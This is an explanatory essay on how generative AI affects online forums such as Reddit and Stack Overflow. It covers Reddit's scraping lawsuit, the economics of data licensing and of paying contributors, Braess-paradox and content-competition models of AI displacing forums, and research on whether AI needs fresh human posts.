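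Reddit filed another suit in New York in October 2025, against the AI search company Perplexity and three firms that collect web data, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Particle News' *Reddit tops Q3 forecasts, lifts outlook as AI ads power growth* mentions the suit alongside Reddit's third-quarter results. Reddit says the data firms got around Google's defences against bots to copy Reddit posts from its results pages. American law forbids people to bypass technical measures that protect copyrighted work, even if they have a good argument that the copying itself is lawful.

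To show where Perplexity got its text, Reddit created a post that only Google's search engine could crawl. Within hours, Perplexity was reproducing the post's contents. This is strong evidence that the text came through Google, but it doesn't settle whether taking it that way was illegal, or whether Reddit can sue over defences that Google built.

Perplexity replied that it doesn't train models on Reddit's posts, and says it summarises and cites them much as people do when they share a link. It accuses Reddit of suing to gain leverage in negotiations with Google and OpenAI. The data firms argue that public pages are open to everyone and that Reddit is claiming control over text it doesn't own. Their argument has some force, since ordinary search engines, archives and academic researchers also depend on copying public pages.

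Perplexity is probably right that the suits affect Reddit's negotiations, whatever else Reddit wants from them. An AI company won't pay more for permission than it expects to lose by going without. Suppose scraping costs $5 million and carries a 10% chance of a $200 million judgment. The expected cost is

$5 million + 0.1 × $200 million = $25 million,

so a licence at $30 million is a bad buy. If a ruling in Reddit's favour raised the chance to 40%, the expected cost would be $85 million. If the courts declared scraping lawful, it would drop to $5 million, and Reddit would struggle to charge more than that for anything a scraper could collect.

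An owner that can't rely on the courts can make scraping harder. Reddit plans to let only logged-in users read the site in some markets, partly to keep AI companies from copying its posts, according to *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026). A login wall would probably raise the price of a licence, because scraping would require thousands of fake accounts, which costs more, and the scraper would find it harder to argue that the pages are public. But the wall makes financial sense only if the extra licensing and advertising income exceeds what the readers it drives away would have brought in.

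### Who should get the money?

Owners have the simplest legal claim to income from AI, because Reddit's and Stack Overflow's terms both let the company use members' posts commercially. Owners also pay for the servers and for the traffic that bots add, so they can fairly charge for a fast data feed or priority access.

This argument is weaker when payments greatly exceed the cost of access. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year mostly for what members wrote, rather than for the use of Reddit's servers, and members agreed to the terms years before anyone could foresee this use of their writing. Stack Overflow's members made a similar complaint when they protested the site's deal with OpenAI.

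Contributors are unlikely to win money from AI companies in court. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees. The settlement covered only books with a registered copyright. Hardly anyone registers a forum answer, and people who post on these sites have already allowed others to use their work for free. At most, the share-alike licence gives Stack Overflow's and Wikipedia's writers a claim to credit.

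Owners could choose to share the income anyway. At the second quarter's rate, Reddit's other revenue comes to $172 million a year, and if it paid out all of it equally,

$172 million ÷ 26 billion posts and comments ≈ 0.7 cents each.

A member with 1,000 posts would get about $6.60 a year. Such a small payment may discourage volunteers more than no payment at all. Reddit could instead pay only for posts that chatbots use. If one post in a thousand qualified, each qualifying post would earn about $6.60. But people would soon write posts to attract chatbots, as Quora's paid members wrote questions to attract traffic, and AI tools would let them do it very quickly.

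There is also a case for charging nothing. Reusing an answer costs its writer nothing, while a charge keeps out users who would benefit, including small AI developers and researchers who can't afford what Google pays. Many Wikipedia editors chose a free licence because they wanted companies as well as individuals to use the text. But servers still cost money, and the readers who used to fund them through donations or by looking at ads no longer see the page. Wikimedia Enterprise is a sensible compromise because the text stays free and only heavy users pay for extra service.

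For a commercial owner, the nearest equivalent would be to spend a fixed share of its licensing income on the community and publish what it bought. Two per cent of Reddit's other revenue is about $3.4 million a year, which is what Li, Hecht and Chancellor estimated it would cost to hire people at American rates for the moderation that volunteers logged in 2020. Reddit could keep its moderators as volunteers and use the money to hire staff to answer their requests, build the detection tools they ask for, and pay experts to review old medical or legal advice that chatbots still repeat.

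## Can AI leave everyone worse off by displacing the forums it learned from?

People switch to a chatbot because it gives them a quicker or better answer, but each person who switches makes the forum a little less useful to those who stay, so everyone could end up worse off. Similarly, in 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can lengthen every driver's journey, because drivers who each choose the fastest route may crowd into the same bottlenecks. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) applies this idea to one AI service and one forum, with Stack Overflow as its example.

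### A choice between an AI and a forum

Time passes in rounds. In each round, everyone with a question takes it either to the AI or to the forum, depending on how useful each was in the round before. The share of people who choose the AI in round *t* is

*p*ₜ = exp(*β* × *A*ₜ₋₁) ÷ [exp(*β* × *A*ₜ₋₁) + exp(*β* × *F*ₜ₋₁)].

*A* is the AI's usefulness to each person who uses it, *F* is the forum's, and the subscript *t* − 1 marks the previous round. The expression exp(*x*) means 2.718 raised to the power *x*. *β* measures how strongly people respond to a difference in usefulness. If *β* is 0, half of people choose the AI however bad it is. If it is very large, nearly everyone chooses whichever option was more useful in the previous round. The formula applies from round 2 onwards, and whoever runs the model sets the share for round 1.

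The AI becomes less useful with each round since its last training, while the forum becomes more useful as more people use it. In the paper's main example,

*A* = 3 × 0.5ᵏ and *F* = 1 − *p*,

where *k* is the number of rounds since training. A freshly trained AI is therefore worth 3, and its value halves every round. A forum that everybody uses is worth 1, and an empty one is worth nothing. Welfare is the average usefulness that people get, *p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *F*. Without the AI, it would be 1 in every round.

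### Seven rounds without retraining

Suppose *β* is 1, everyone tries the AI in round 1, and the company never retrains it. Welfare in round 1 is 3. The AI was worth 3 and the empty forum 0, so the share choosing the AI in round 2 is

exp(3) ÷ [exp(3) + exp(0)] ≈ 0.95.

By then the AI is worth 1.5 and the forum 0.05, so welfare is 0.95 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 1.43. In round 3, 81% of people still choose the AI, although it is now worth less than a full forum would be.

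| Round | Share choosing the AI | AI's usefulness | Forum's usefulness | Welfare | Total welfare so far | Total with only the forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.50 | 0.05 | 1.43 | 4.43 | 2 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 5.07 | 3 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 5.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 5.79 | 5 |
| 6 | 42% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 6.16 | 6 |
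| 7 | 38% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 6.56 | 7 |

The early gain keeps users ahead through round 6. After that they are behind, and over 20 rounds they get a total of 12.2 instead of 20.

Much of that loss occurs because people choose carelessly when *β* is 1. In the long run, about a third of them keep going to an AI that is worth almost nothing, and their absence keeps the forum weak. If *β* is 10, nearly everyone is back on the forum by round 8, and the total over 20 rounds is 19.4, so users still lose, but only slightly.

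### What a profit-seeking company would do

In this example, a company would reduce its profit by failing to retrain its AI. It earns 1 for serving all the users for one round, and pays 0.6 a round to run the service and 0.504 each time it trains the AI. It therefore loses money in any round when fewer than 60% of users choose the AI. Its most profitable schedule is to train in rounds 1, 4, 7, 9, 12, 14 and 17.

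| Schedule over 20 rounds | Users' total welfare | Company's total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only the forum | 20.0 | none |
| Train once | 12.2 | −3.3 |
| Train seven times (most profitable) | 29.6 | 0.9 |
| Train every round | 57.2 | −3.0 |

The company trains less often than users would like, but users still get about 50% more than they would from the forum alone.

The result changes if users have nowhere else to go. In another of the paper's examples, people always pick whichever option was more useful last time. They all start with the AI, so the forum is empty, and even a very stale AI is better than an empty forum. The company therefore keeps every user without retraining and has no reason to pay for it. Users get a benefit of 3 in the first round, then 1.5, then 0.75 and so on, for a total that never exceeds 6, while the forum would have given them 1 in every round. They would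 all gain by going back together, but anyone who goes back alone finds the forum empty.

A rival AI company could break this trap by training more often, but the model includes only one AI company. Taitler and Ben-Porat suggest that a regulator could limit the time between trainings. In their main example, training every four rounds leaves users slightly better off than the forum alone would, while training every five leaves them worse off in the long run.

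The model also omits the AI's dependence on the forum. Training restores the AI's usefulness to 3 even if nobody has posted since the previous training. The paradox can therefore arise whenever the forum is hard to revive, even without a shortage of training text. A shortage would make matters worse, particularly if AI output filled the gap. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and colleagues, 2026) models people who can do a task themselves, leave it to AI or not do it at all, while AI trained on its own earlier output loses accuracy and variety. The effect on welfare depends on how severe that loss is and how much reason people had to do the work before AI.

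### A model in which human work survives

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, creators compete for an audience, and each one's share of the attention equals their share of all the content, adjusted for quality. The AI's output is

*G* = *α* × *s*ᵇ,

where *s* is the total content that people are creating now, *α* is how efficiently the AI uses it, and *b*, between 0 and 1, is how quickly the AI's output grows with it. This AI never goes out of date, but it gets weaker if people create less.

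When creators can use AI themselves, the least efficient switch to it and the most efficient keep working by hand. In simulations, stronger AI reduced the total that people created and their total gain from creating. But those who kept working by hand created more and gained more on average, because they had fewer human rivals. In a version with several subjects, people moved from popular subjects to niche ones once the AI was strong enough.

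The creators don't always reach a stable set of choices, however. Yao and colleagues construct a case with two creators in which the first switches to AI and the second responds by producing less. The AI then has less to learn from, so the first goes back to working by hand. That makes AI attractive to the second creator, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed.

The two models differ mainly in how departures affect the people who stay. Suppose ten people create 10 units of content each and the AI adds 100, so each person gets 10 ÷ 200 = 5% of the attention. If five people leave, the AI's output falls to about 71 (with *b* at 0.5), and each of the remaining five gets 10 ÷ 121 ≈ 8.3%. They benefit from the departures as long as the audience stays about the same size. But if the audience halves along with the human content, 8.3% of the new audience is only 4.1% of the old audience, so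 the departures leave them with less than the 5% they started with.

Yao and colleagues prove that competition with a separate AI has a single stable outcome if the audience responds to human content no more strongly than the AI's output does. That condition excludes the case in which the audience halves, which most resembles a forum with a strong network effect. Stack Overflow has features of both the forum model and the contest model, because its answerers lost questions as well as rivals after ChatGPT's release. On balance the forum model fits it better, while the contest model suits a blogger whose readers come for that blog alone.

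The contest model also differs in that it includes creators' gains but not readers'. Human writing could survive in this model while people who use AI get worse answers.

### Does AI still go out of date?

A programmer in late 2026 can give a coding agent an error from software released last month. The agent can search the web for the documentation, read the source code, run the script and try a fix. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a system that looks up the official documentation for each library (a package of reusable code) a task needs, and extracts short working examples before the model writes the program. The information is then as recent as the documentation, regardless of when the model's training ended.

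Searching and testing don't have to be perfect to prevent the harm in Taitler and Ben-Porat's main example. If they keep the AI's usefulness from falling below 1.3, less than half its value when fresh, users do better in every round than they would with only the forum, even if the company never retrains the AI.

Models without such help get worse at recent questions, though by much less than half. In *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered Stack Overflow questions unaided and averaged 6.59 on those from before its training cutoff and 5.44 on later ones, a drop of 17%. GPT-4o's average fell 14%, from 6.97 to 5.97. Some of the decline may be because the later questions were harder, since people had begun taking the easy ones to chatbots. But an average can also hide a much larger drop for brand-new software.

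*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports a steeper fall. GPT-4o solved 52.0% of Java tasks from before its training cutoff but only 32.8% of later ones, and in Scala its success rate fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. In Haskell and OCaml, which are rare in training data, its success rate was low throughout. The study suggests that GPT-4o may have seen some of the older tasks during training. If so, the drop in Java came more from an inflated earlier score than from outdated knowledge. Even then, GPT-4o would have solved fewer of the older tasks if nobody had published solutions to them.

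### Where there is little to learn from

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models on the same 227 hard tasks in nine programming languages. The models solved 59–89% of the tasks in Python and Java, 27–84% in less common languages such as Lua and Racket, and 0–1% in Gleam and MoonBit, which were both new. In July 2025, GitHub had 21.5 million public projects in Python, 2,900 in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit. Further training on the little code available raised success in the new languages to about 15%, and refining the method raised it above 25%.

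That looks like strong evidence that AI needs public code, but it doesn't show that AI needs public discussion. A programming language could lose its forum and still have plenty of public code to learn from. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, were also older. They had one attempt at each task and couldn't run their code to find errors.

Newer agents work much better with unfamiliar software. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote new libraries, which nobody could have discussed in public. Three other agents, with no internet access, then used each library to write programs. These programs passed 84–87% of tests on average, about the same as programs written with a well-known library or without one.

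The agents seem to have used the new libraries, even though every task was possible without one. The study also gave programs a combined score for correctness and simplicity, and a good library makes a program simpler. The average score was 34.3 without a library, 46.6 with a well-known one and 48.9 with new ones written by Claude Opus 5.5. The agents had evidently learned to use unfamiliar code from the library itself, although the code wasn't entirely unfamiliar, since in 11 of the 15 cases the new libraries reproduced the main ideas of existing ones. Bad design also mattered, as the agents did worse with libraries by DeepSeek V4 Pro than with none.

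AI could make programmers slower to adopt better tools even if its answers stay accurate. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that models recommended libraries of similar popularity whether a question was old or recent. That is sensible advice for most people, but a new library that AI seldom recommends will have fewer users, and so less public discussion for the next model to learn from.

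For programming, AI depends much less on new forum answers than it did in 2024. It still needs people to report problems that documentation doesn't cover and quick tests don't reveal, such as a cloud service that fails only under heavy load. Outside programming, such reports make up a much larger share of what people want to know, since an agent can't test a dishwasher's lifespan or a patient's recovery. If appliance owners and patients stop posting, AI will have only old reports and accounts from manufacturers and hospitals. So far, forums with this kind of knowledge seem to have lost fewer posts than Stack Overflow.

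### Private conversations as a substitute

AI companies can also learn from their own users. Suppose a chatbot suggests a fix, a programmer replies that it didn't work, and its second suggestion solves the problem. The company now has a record of a new error and its solution, even though nobody has posted either publicly.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on real conversations, including users' replies to answers, and reported clear improvements over strong alternatives. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that learning from users' replies helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. It is also hard to interpret why a user stops replying, because they may have solved the problem or given up. Coding agents leave clearer evidence, since their logs can show whether a program passed its tests.

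But nobody else can answer a question asked in a private conversation with a chatbot. On Stack Overflow, the programmer with the decoding error got her fix from someone unconnected to her project. If she had instead asked a chatbot that couldn't solve the problem, the log would contain only the failed attempt, unless she later found the fix and came back to mention it.

Suppose 100 people meet a new error, and each has a 2% chance of finding the fix and telling their chatbot. If one company has all 100 conversations, the chance that it learns the fix is

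1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If four companies have 25 conversations each and don't share them, each has only a 40% chance of learning the answer. A single public answer would have been enough for all four. Relying on logs therefore favours the company with the most users, which has the least reason to share what it learns.

Researchers lose access too. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) calls the site's archive the largest available record of how developers combine languages, and argues that logs of AI conversations can't replicate it. Some logs are public. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) uses 5,851 real sessions with coding agents, which anyone may download after accepting the terms, but Stack Overflow's archive holds thousands of times as many questions.

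### Sending the hard questions back

Another option is for AI to answer only some questions and leave the rest to the forum, where they produce new training data. *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025), a follow-up to the Braess-type model, shows that this can benefit both the AI company and its users. But in practice, users who got no answer would probably try a competitor's chatbot.

Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, propose that the AI company pass on to a forum the questions its model handles badly. Each week the company offers up to 100 questions, and the forum publishes no more than 50, chosen by its own rules. Neither side has to reveal how it chooses. The forum gets interesting questions, and the company gets expert answers to learn from. Neither side pays the other, because payment could crowd out volunteers' motivation and make the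 forum dependent on the company.

They simulated a year of this exchange, from July 2024 to July 2025, using about 396,000 questions from Stack Overflow and four other Stack Exchange communities. They measured the company's benefit from a question by the question's perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts its text, and the forum's benefit by the number of views. The two were almost uncorrelated (the average correlation was −0.06), so the questions that would teach a model most were usually not the ones that attracted readers.

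The company therefore does better if it learns what the forum tends to accept. Suppose one question has a perplexity of 100 and a 10% chance of acceptance, while another has a perplexity of 60 and a 50% chance. The first has an expected value of 10 and the second 30, so the company should offer the second. The table compares this strategy with two simpler ones. The percentages in the table are shares of the best result each side achieved when both revealed everything.

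| How the company picks 100 questions | Company's share of its best result | Forum's share of its best result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14–16% | 37% |
| Highest perplexity | 38–50% | 25–31% |
| Highest perplexity × chance of acceptance | 51–63% | 58–70% |

Considering the forum's preferences more than doubled the forum's benefit compared with offering the highest-perplexity questions, and the company gained too. The shares probably understate the results, because each side's best result came from a different method and no single arrangement would have given both.

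But nobody answered any questions in the simulation, and no model learned anything. The questions came from Stack Exchange, not from failed conversations with a chatbot. High perplexity can also mean that a question is badly written rather than new. One high-perplexity title, "GitHub uploaded file output trouble", also got very few views. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a current model might struggle with different questions. Views are also a poor measure of what a forum needs, because many people can read a question without answering it.

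The forum also needs to regularly update its rule for choosing questions. Fono and colleagues trained a program to predict which questions would be popular, and updated it every 13 weeks. A version they trained only once did worse than random guessing by the end of the year.

The simulation has one AI company and one forum. With several companies, each could wait for another to supply the questions and then train on the public answers, so all might supply too few. Users would also have to agree to let the company publish their questions, which may contain an employer's code. Someone would also have to answer volunteers' follow-up questions, such as which program produced a file.

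At 50 questions a week, the exchange would add about 217 a month, over a fifth of the 969 that Stack Overflow received in September 2026. Experts who have run out of questions to answer would welcome more, but they might not want to answer these. Many of the site's members objected when it sold their posts to OpenAI, and they might object just as strongly to correcting an AI company's mistakes for free.
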